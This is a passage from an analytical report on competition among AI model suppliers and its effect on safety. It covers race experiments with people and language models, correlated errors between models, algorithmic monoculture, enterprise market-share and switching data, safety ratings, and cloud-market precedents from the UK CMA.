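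In the three-supplier case, a month's head start improves a supplier's odds against a rival by about 8 percent. If customers valued a month of extra safety work enough to offset two-thirds of κ, the hurdle would fall from 8.3 to about 3.3 percent a month, which is below the original hurdle for two suppliers. If they valued the safety work more than the head start, a supplier would improve its odds by delaying.

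How customers judge safety also affects when suppliers release their models. Choi and colleagues note that the first mover's extra market share can be read as a premium for a model that has proved safe in use. Buyers who insist on a track record would then give suppliers a reason to release early and start building one. If buyers could judge the testing itself, they would instead reward the supplier that waited.

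## Controlled experiments on racing and on shared failure

The models of suppliers' races depend on assumptions about how competitors respond to prizes, risks and each other. Researchers have observed such responses in a simple game, played by people in one experiment and by language models in another. Others have studied shared failure by checking whether different AI models make the same mistakes.

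### A race for a two-pound prize

The game derives from *To regulate or not* (2019), a model in which companies that skip safety procedures save money and move faster. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play it in pairs. Each player took the role of a company and chose between a Safe and an Unsafe move in every round, under these rules:

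- A Safe move advances the company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5.
- Each round pays both players 1 point if both play Safe and 2 if both play Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The average is nine rounds.
- The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points. Tied players split them.
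- A winning or tied player may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A hundred points were worth £2, on top of a fixed payment of £2. In a race of nine rounds, a player who makes the same move throughout can expect these points:

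| Own moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who always play Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always play Safe. At 60 and 90 percent, always playing Unsafe makes sense only against a rival who does the same. But a single Unsafe move beats a rival who always plays Safe. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything and raises the expected reward from 59 points to 99. Players therefore have an incentive to play Unsafe occasionally at every level of risk.

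Of 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, 340 finished. From the second round on, they played Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but participants did not.

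The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its rate was higher, and the difference is narrowly significant by the usual statistical test, but 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and the pairing of players.

The rival's previous move was a better predictor. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. Part of this difference may come from pairs that were reckless throughout. In a regression that gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect of the rival's move was less than half as large as in the comparable main regression, and it just missed statistical significance.

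The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe play when both players had just played Safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When players had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimated association was negative. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so confirming them would require a new sample.

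### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with people at 56 percent. The models also responded to risk in different ways:

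| Share of Unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, playing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

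Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of companies increased, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

Running more races would not have been enough to isolate the effect of extra rivals, because adding companies also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns a third of a point per round when there are three companies and loses a fifth of a point per round when there are five. Pham and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the results about the effect of group size.

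It is doubtful whether the models were reasoning about the race at all. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the comparison with people did not take this test, and the stronger ones may well understand the game better. But their choices depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the description of the company's executive changed from the most cautious of six to the most risk-seeking, Unsafe play rose by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points in every model tested this way, and those rates mostly show how models follow instructions.

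### From players to companies

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited their human players online and did not require experience running a company. A setback cost them little more than £2. People may care little about a 90 percent chance of losing that much but take a 10 percent chance of bankruptcy very seriously. Companies also have boards, lawyers and months to decide. The percentages are therefore almost useless for estimating how often a supplier would cut corners.

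The tendency to copy a rival is more likely to hold outside the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that it also appears in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each gains by defecting. Copying can lead rivals to slow down as well as speed up, and Fudenberg and Koh's safe pace depends on firms responding to each other in roughly this way.

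Neither experiment tests whether competition reduces safety. Every player had a rival, so there was no group without competition for comparison. The experiments also had no customers who might prefer the safer company, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. In Gan's model and the fixed-pool model, by contrast, much of the danger arises because a catastrophe hurts everyone. A more relevant experiment would keep the payoffs the same while adding rivals, and would let some players buy from others.

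### Ten deployers and one fault

Suppose ten deployers handle the same kinds of case and each one's product fails on 1 percent of them. The failures may be independent, or they may all come from one flaw in a shared model.

| | Independent faults | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per case | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one product fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 100 |

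Over a million cases, there are about 100,000 failures either way. If each failure does the same damage, the total is the same whether or not they happen together. Failing together matters when people rely on one product to make up for another's failures. If one hospital's software misses a drug interaction, a patient can get a useful second opinion elsewhere, but not if every hospital's software misses it. It also matters when damage grows faster than the number of failures, as when many banks misjudge the same loan.

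If the deployers are split equally between two suppliers whose models fail independently, all ten products fail together on only 1 case in 10,000, a hundredth as often as with one supplier. If the two models fail on exactly the same cases, the second supplier makes no difference. The benefit of having more suppliers depends on how much their models' errors overlap.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

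Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Using only these questions avoids treating models as similar merely because both are usually right. On the public leaderboard Helm, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace's public leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

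Sharing a supplier raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace but only 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Counting suppliers would not have revealed the overlap between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

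Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. By chance, they would agree on 65.3 percent of the questions, with both right on 64 percent and both picking the same wrong answer on 1.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

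Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that similarity rose with capability. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A deployer that uses one supplier's model to check another's may therefore get a weaker check than it expects.

Both papers cover models that are now old, but newer tests support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two answers. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.42 for models from different suppliers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones.

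Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an effective number of independent models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ their average error correlation. For GPT, Claude and Grok, ρ was 0.56, so the three carried about as much independent information as 1.4 models. At that correlation, no number of additional suppliers could raise the figure above 1/ρ, or 1.8.

With a correlation of 0.42, two suppliers' models would fail together on 0.43 percent of the ten deployers' cases. Adding the second supplier would cut the chance of total failure by a little more than half, instead of by the 99 percent expected if failures were independent. A second supplier would still protect a deployer in other ways, for instance against outages like those that cloud customers face.

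Faulty answer keys may account for part of the correlation. Suppose two models each misjudge 5 percent of cases, independently of each other, and the reference answer is wrong in 3 percent. Both would score about 92 percent, and their recorded errors would correlate at 0.33 even though their real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 percent of the reference answers hardly affected their results for weaker open-weight models. But those models are wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels matter less for them than for frontier models. Kim and colleagues raise the related problem that some wrong answers are nearly right, and every good model may choose them.

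Similar results from tasks without multiple-choice answers make it unlikely that this is the whole story:

- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- **Estimating quantities.** In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), two attempts by the same small model had errors that correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for attempts by different models. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.
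- **Programming.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes tests by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by different models failed the same checks far more often than independence would predict. Combining five programs by majority vote brought less than half of the expected gain in reliability.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and value did not explain. Pairs of more capable models traded more alike, while sharing a supplier had no significant effect. With only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest supplier effect.

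They then simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value. When they all read the same false commentary, prices in an all-AI market strayed five to seven times as far from true value as in the baseline. Each market used only one model, so the simulation does not show how much a mixture of models would have helped.

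The models that differ most from the others are often weaker. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. Adding five of the small models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of models from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

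None of these researchers has established why capable models make similar errors, though overlapping training data and similar post-training are plausible causes. The researchers also did not measure harmful failures in finished products, where a deployer's own instructions, filters and fine-tuning could make the errors less similar. The evidence is still strong enough to reject the assumption that five suppliers provide five independent chances of catching a mistake. Similarity could also affect when firms release models, since in Choi and colleagues' model it gives firms more reason to release early.

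### Why firms may choose the same model anyway

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is a sudden shock, like a disease that wipes out a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Under two fairly mild conditions on the rankings, there is always a level of accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm although both would do better without it. The argument runs as follows:

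1. If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. An equally accurate but independent ranking would serve it better, because its first choice might still be available.
2. The algorithm must therefore be somewhat more accurate than a human evaluator before a firm prefers it. At one particular accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two.
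3. At that point, a firm earns the same whether it joins its rival in using the algorithm or relies on its own evaluator.
4. But a firm with its own evaluator does better against a rival that also uses one, since a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm.
5. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, and both are still worse off.

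Diversity is thus partly an externality. A deployer that picks a different model makes total failure less likely for everyone, but it alone bears the loss if that model is less accurate. A market with many suppliers may still have too little diversity if deployers all choose the leading one.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere.

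In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues found both harms and benefits when employers share a model. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, as ranked by its model. If every employer used the same model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview. With 20 different models, about 20 percent got none, but that share would have been 0.3 percent if the rankings had been independent. When employers competed to fill a limited number of jobs, those using the latest models from five companies hired better candidates than any other group using language models. But applicants who found work got jobs they liked more when all employers used the same model, because the favored candidates had several offers to choose from. Shared errors in medical software, such as omitting the same drug from patients' notes at every hospital, have no comparable benefit.

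## Market data on shares, prices, switching and the demand for safety

Deployers may choose the same model even when many are available, so the number of suppliers is a poor measure of how dependent their customers are. Market shares are a better measure, but they range from a near-duopoly to a fairly open market, depending on what one counts.

### Shares by spending, usage and revenue

The market looks most concentrated when measured by spending. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026), estimates that Anthropic now receives 55 percent of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. These shares give an HHI of about 4,070, equivalent to two and a half suppliers of equal size. A year earlier, the three had 40, 27 and 21 percent. Aigazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market*, a summary of Menlo's 2025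 figures, puts Meta's share at 8 percent. The HHI for that year was therefore about 2,840, equivalent to three and a half equal suppliers.

The HHI is lower when shares are measured by usage instead of revenue, because open-weight models are cheap. They handle 19 percent of enterprise usage, measured in tokens (the word fragments suppliers bill by), but earn 4 percent of the revenue. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳 [Yue], 2026) gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and about $0.70 for closed ones. If prices were uniform within each group, shares of tokens would give an HHI of about 3,050.

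The open-weight segment is concentrated, with an HHI of about 4,130. Chinese models account for 89 percent of US enterprise spending on open-weight models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi alone accounts for 61 percent. Kimi's large share raises the risk that many deployers will fail in the same way. It does not give Moonshot the bargaining power that the same share would give Anthropic, because Moonshot cannot cut off a deployer that already has a copy of the model.

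Revenue would be the best measure, but the public figures are patchy. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of it from enterprises. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together earn $122.7 billion a year from enterprise deployment. If OpenAI's share of that matched its share of API spending, it would be about $40 billion a year, which equals OpenAI's entire revenue at its third-quarter rate, including consumer subscriptions. Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models through its cloud may explain some of the difference, but Menlo's dollar totals still look rough. Anthropic's stock market listing should help, because listed companies have to publish audited accounts.

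The two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, are almost level in number of customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks payments by US businesses that use Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, which makes Elon Musk's Grok models.

Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses bring in 80 percent of the two leaders' revenue, so the average firm in that group spends about 400 times as much as the average firm outside it. Most of the big spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A supplier that hopes to win sales through safety therefore has to win them mainly from these firms, and what hospitals and travel agencies want matters much less.

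OpenAI leads instead when companies name the main platform on which they build agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In a survey of 162 enterprises reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 33 percent named OpenAI, 24 percent Google and only 11 percent Anthropic.

### Two investors, two leaders

The survey that disagrees most with Menlo's comes from another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies and put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56 percent. Each firm has invested in the company its survey ranks first. Menlo has invested in Anthropic through several funding rounds, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*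 (2025) notes, and a16z has invested in OpenAI.

| What the source counts | Date | Largest shares | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API spending (Menlo Ventures) | Late 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | about 2,840 | 3.5 |
| API spending (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | about 4,070 | 2.5 |
| Model spending, large companies (Wang and colleagues) | January 2026 | OpenAI 56% | at least 3,140 | at most 3.2 |
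| Main agent platform (Marshall) | August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | at least 1,770 | at most 5.6 |
| Open-weight spending (Yue) | September 2026 | Kimi 61%, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11% | about 4,130 | 2.4 |

The a16z and Menlo samples differ enough to explain much of the disagreement, though self-interest may have shaped the choice of method. a16z surveyed companies on several continents with at least $500 million in annual revenue and left out AI coding start-ups. That omission probably excluded some of Anthropic's best customers, since a16z found Anthropic ahead in software development. Menlo's latest survey covered nearly 400 decision-makers at US enterprises and asked specifically about API spending.

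Menlo's trend also needs some caution because its sample changed from 150 technical leaders in mid-2025, some of them at start-ups, to 500 US executives later that year and then to the 400. A random sample of 400 firms would contain only about four from the top 1 percent. If spending is as uneven among Menlo's respondents as among Ramp's customers, the answers of a few big spenders could move a supplier's share by several points. The measured HHI rose from 2,840 to 4,070, which is enough to make some real increase likely, though its exact size is uncertain.

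### Falling prices and changing leaders

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes falling prices and frequent changes among the leading developers, which are unusual in a market this concentrated. Its main indicator is a price-performance frontier, made up of the cheapest model at each level of quality. Over three years the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from 2 to 8, and a typical stay lasted only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

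The frontier includes cheap models of modest ability, so not all of these eight developers are contenders for the most capable model. A company that needs translations can choose among more of them than one that needs the best model for programming. Lower token prices also don't always make work cheaper, since an agent that uses ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price costs twice as much to run. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow.

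*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines which models customers use, with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. (Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon.) In December 2025, ten models carried about 60 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, and none of the ten had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. The number of companies whose models were available on OpenRouter nearly doubled, from 43 to 85, but almost all the newcomers offered open-weight models, and the number of companies offering closed models stayed at ten from April onward.

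High concentration and strong rivalry can exist together. Suppose the company with the best model always takes 80 percent of spending, its only rival takes the rest, and the two swap places every six months. The HHI stays at 6,800, yet neither company's position is secure.

That combination is a concern for safety because it corresponds to the conditions that make suppliers hurry in Gan's model, a large prize and a large advantage from being early. Closed suppliers also seem to compete more by releasing new models than by changing list prices. Weighted by usage, prices changed in 0.9 percent of weeks for closed models, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models, and new closed models often entered at about their predecessors' prices.

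It is unclear how much business an early release takes from competitors. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Demirer and colleagues saw it replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, with little effect on other companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed mostly to bring in new usage. If customers tend to upgrade with their existing supplier, a supplier that delays a release by a month loses less than it would under the race models' assumptions. These are before-and-after comparisons on one marketplace, so they may miss customers who switch slowly.

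Price competition also discourages spending on safety, most strongly where models are cheapest. If monitoring for misuse cost $0.05 per million tokens, it would equal 7 percent of the average price for closed models but 38 percent for open-weight models. Companies that host the same open-weight model sell nearly the same product, so a host that added monitoring would have to charge more or earn less.

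In Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate, a 10 percent price cut brings a host about 12 percent more usage, which is a weak response for models that are technically identical. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a host could charge ten times its running costs. But it probably captures only what customers do within days, and some of the response comes from OpenRouter's automatic routing. Customers may be much more sensitive to price over a year.

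Concentration is also higher within particular uses than in the overall market. On OpenRouter, the HHI for translation approached 8,000, which is about what it would be if one supplier had 89 percent of the market and another had 11 percent. The HHI for programming, health and marketing was between 3,000 and 5,000. A fault in one popular model could therefore affect most products in a field even when the overall market looks balanced.

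### Customers with several suppliers

Customers can punish a careless supplier only if they can switch to another. Many companies already pay more than one. In October 2026, 56.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent (44.8 + 40.6), so at least 28.6 percent paid both, which is at least half of the businesses paying for AI. In the a16z survey, the share of large companies using or testing three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 percent in less than a year.

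A firm that pays two suppliers but sends nearly all its traffic to one may still need months to switch to the other. Demirer and colleagues found that by mid-2025 about half of Azure's customers used more than one model in a month, but most of those sent over 90 percent of their traffic to a single model. They think most of these firms were experimenting. The figures also overstate how many firms had a second supplier, because two models from OpenAI count as more than one.

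There is little evidence of actual switching between suppliers. According to BigDATAwire (2025), Menlo's mid-2025 survey found that 11 percent of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same one. Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising and that many OpenAI customers keep older models because they still work well enough. Between May and October, the share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic rose from 41 to 44.8 percent, and the share paying OpenAI rose from 39 to 40.6 percent. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) interprets Ramp's data as a sign that firms switch suppliers easily, but since both shares rose, the changes could have occurred with few customers leaving either supplier.

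Shares of spending can also shift in a growing market without customers switching suppliers. Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent in a year. If API spending grew as fast as Menlo's total for enterprise AI, which rose 5.4-fold, Google's sales still more than doubled. Suppliers have mainly been competing for new work. A reputation for safety would then matter most when a company chooses a model for a new product, and a later lapse might cost the supplier surprisingly little revenue.

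### What buyers say about safety

The figure most favorable to safety comes from Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted by the programmer Willison (2024). Asked why they moved to a new model, organizations cited security and safety most often, at 46 percent, followed by price at 44, performance at 42 and expanded capabilities at 41. The percentages are nearly equal, and respondents could give several reasons. According to BigDATAwire, Menlo's mid-2025 report concluded that performance determines the choice of supplier.

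The bigger problem is that "security and safety" covers protection of outsiders as well as of the buyer and its customers. A hospital will pay for private records, a secure transcription app and accurate notes, but it has little reason to pay for a safeguard meant to stop people from using the model to scam strangers. A respondent who ticked the box could have meant either kind of protection, but much more likely meant protection of the buyer and its customers.

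Other surveys had similar results. Large companies told a16z that they preferred closed models partly because of data security, along with the pace of improvement and a shortage of AI staff. About 80 percent were comfortable using models hosted by the companies that make them, up from around 40 percent in March 2024. Begeek lists data restrictions, performance and price among the reasons firms change models. None of these reasons is about harm to people outside the transaction.

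The two kinds of protection can conflict. A supplier that immediately deletes a customer's text protects the customer's secrets but loses a record that might have revealed fraud or an attempt to make a weapon. If buyers reward deletion but not monitoring, market pressure will improve confidentiality at the expense of detecting misuse.

Safety could also affect how much companies buy. The OECD warns that worries about security, safety and operational risks could slow adoption, especially of agents with access to a company's other systems. Suppliers would then have a shared interest in reassuring customers. The OECD adds that the same worries could raise switching costs and favor large companies able to sell AI and cybersecurity together. Demand for safety may therefore make the market more concentrated.

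### What purchases show

Buyers pay much more for closed models than the models' test scores would justify. Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 87 percent less than closed models after controlling for scores on a set of ability tests and a few technical features, so closed models cost over seven times as much. Closed models still kept most of the traffic, so these customers place a high value on something other than measured ability.

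Safety might explain part of the premium. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the premium could reflect abilities that the tests miss, a stronger brand, privacy concerns or better customer support. Their price analysis has no measure of safety, so it cannot separate these explanations. If customers do pay more for a supplier they trust, they may be trusting it not to leak their data.

Buyers in sensitive fields do not clearly pay more. On OpenRouter, legal users paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, while users doing search engine optimization, the work of moving websites up search rankings, paid $1.40. The legal users may be law firms that get adequate safety from inexpensive models, or they may be small developers trying things out.

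Open-weight models grew from 11 to 19 percent of enterprise usage in a year. Price and control over one's own data could easily explain this growth, but it suggests that losing a supplier's monitoring does little to deter enterprises.

### Safety ratings and market shares

Independent ratings offer another test, since a market that rewards safety should favor the suppliers with better scores. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year, partly to create pressure for safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies in six areas. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators for the July edition, drawing mainly on public documents and a survey of the companies.

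eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The top three rank in the same order in Menlo's spending data, and the correlation between their scores and spending shares is almost exactly 1.

That agreement is very weak evidence, because three companies fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The agreement also depends on which shares one uses. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that the large companies in a16z's survey expected OpenAI to get 53 percent of their model spending in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18 percent each. With those figures, the correlation is about −0.1.

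Changes in share fit even less well with the idea that customers reward safety. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models and is graded in the index as xAI, gained customers faster than either leader in October 2026. Its share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in one month. Kharazian credits its coding tools, a popular agent and its large supply of computing power. Google had the third-best grade, but its share of API spending more than halved. Moonshot, which receives the most US spending on open-weight models, is not among the nine graded companies, so its customers could not have used the index to judge it.

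The scores partly reflect openness. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and three of the four got an F. They may well be less careful, but a company that does good safety work without disclosing it would also lose marks. eWeek points out that the scores do not certify how safely a given model behaves in use. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index focuses on disclosure, so a supplier that scores well on it is easier to judge but does not necessarily have safer models.

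Even a strong correlation between safety and commercial success across many suppliers would not show that safety wins customers. A successful supplier can afford more safety researchers and fuller reports. Skilled staff could also improve both a model's abilities and its safeguards, while customers might be paying only for the abilities. Nor would the lack of a correlation show that buyers don't care about safety. If every leading supplier meets the minimum that buyers insist on, safety will have no visible effect on shares, even though falling below that minimum would be disastrous for a supplier.

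### Separating safety from everything else

Better evidence would need to vary safety while holding ability and price fixed. In a choice experiment, purchasing managers would compare offers that differ in price, ability, protection of their own data and protection of outsiders. Researchers could then estimate the value of an offer as

V = a × ability − b × price + c × own protection + d × protection of others.

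The ratio d/b is the most a buyer will pay to protect others. If b is 2 per dollar and d is 0.02, a buyer would accept a price rise of up to one cent per million tokens for the safeguard. The $0.05 monitoring cost in the earlier example would be five times that limit. Separate estimates of c and d would also show how much of the 46 percent in Menlo's survey concerned people other than the buyer.

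People often say in surveys that they would spend more than they actually do, so purchase data would be a useful check. Demirer and colleagues compare companies hosting the same open-weight model on the same day, a method that could be used here. If some hosts added a filter against misuse and others did not, the difference in usage would show demand for the filter, provided that the hosts were otherwise alike and customers knew about it.

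Safety incidents could help too, but researchers would need many of them. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), so random error in a share near 45 percent is below 0.2 percentage points. But ordinary product launches can move a supplier's share by one or two points in a month, so the loss of customers after a single safety failure would be hard to tell apart from the effect of a competitor's new release. Researchers would also need records of which firms left, how much they had been spending and where they went. To connect those losses to safety investment, they would need to know what each supplier spends on safety.

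## Evidence from cloud computing and other industries

Companies have been buying foundation models in large amounts for only about three years, which is too short to show what happens to a supplier that neglects safety. Cloud computing has a longer record, and it is the closest precedent for how a few large suppliers treat customers who depend on them, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google lead that market and also sell access to models.

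### Cloud customers rarely leave

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Cloud services market investigation* (July 2025) concludes that competition in cloud services is not working well. In 2024 Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for computing infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5 to 10 percent. Those shares imply an HHI of about 1,800 to 3,400. On Menlo's figures, the HHI for enterprise spending on model APIs was within that range in late 2025, at about 2,840, but had risen above it by September 2026, to about 4,070.

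Cloud customers switch suppliers much less often than foundation model customers do. Less than 1 percent of cloud customers switch in a year, and at that rate more than nine in ten would still be with their original supplier after a decade. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, 11 percent of teams had changed their model supplier within a year. The two figures measure different things, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

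Leaving a cloud provider is expensive. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out, which are hardest on smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Services also differ in features and interfaces, so a customer that moves may have to rewrite software and retrain staff. Discounts for committing to a level of spending also tie customers in, but the CMA found that they did no harm in their present form, because rivals could profitably compete against them.

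A deployer that calls a model through an API usually has less to move than a cloud customer. It can quickly send its text to another supplier instead, though it must then rewrite prompts and repeat its tests. Its position becomes more like a cloud customer's when the supplier also stores its files, its fine-tuned version of the model and its agents' working records.

Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for a number of years. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5 percent above the competitive level would cost UK customers about an extra £500 million a year. Its findings cover prices, choice and innovation, but do not estimate how lock-in affects security.

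The CMA also objected to Microsoft's software licences. Many businesses run Windows Server and Microsoft's database software in the cloud, and AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for these products than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. Suppose Microsoft sells a licence for $100 on its own cloud and for $110 to AWS. AWS would have to provide everything else for $10 less to match Microsoft's price. The foreclosure condition predicts such worse terms for rivals when most customers who leave a rival switch to the supplier's own product. Microsoft and AWS rejected the decision, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*.

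### What changed in 2026

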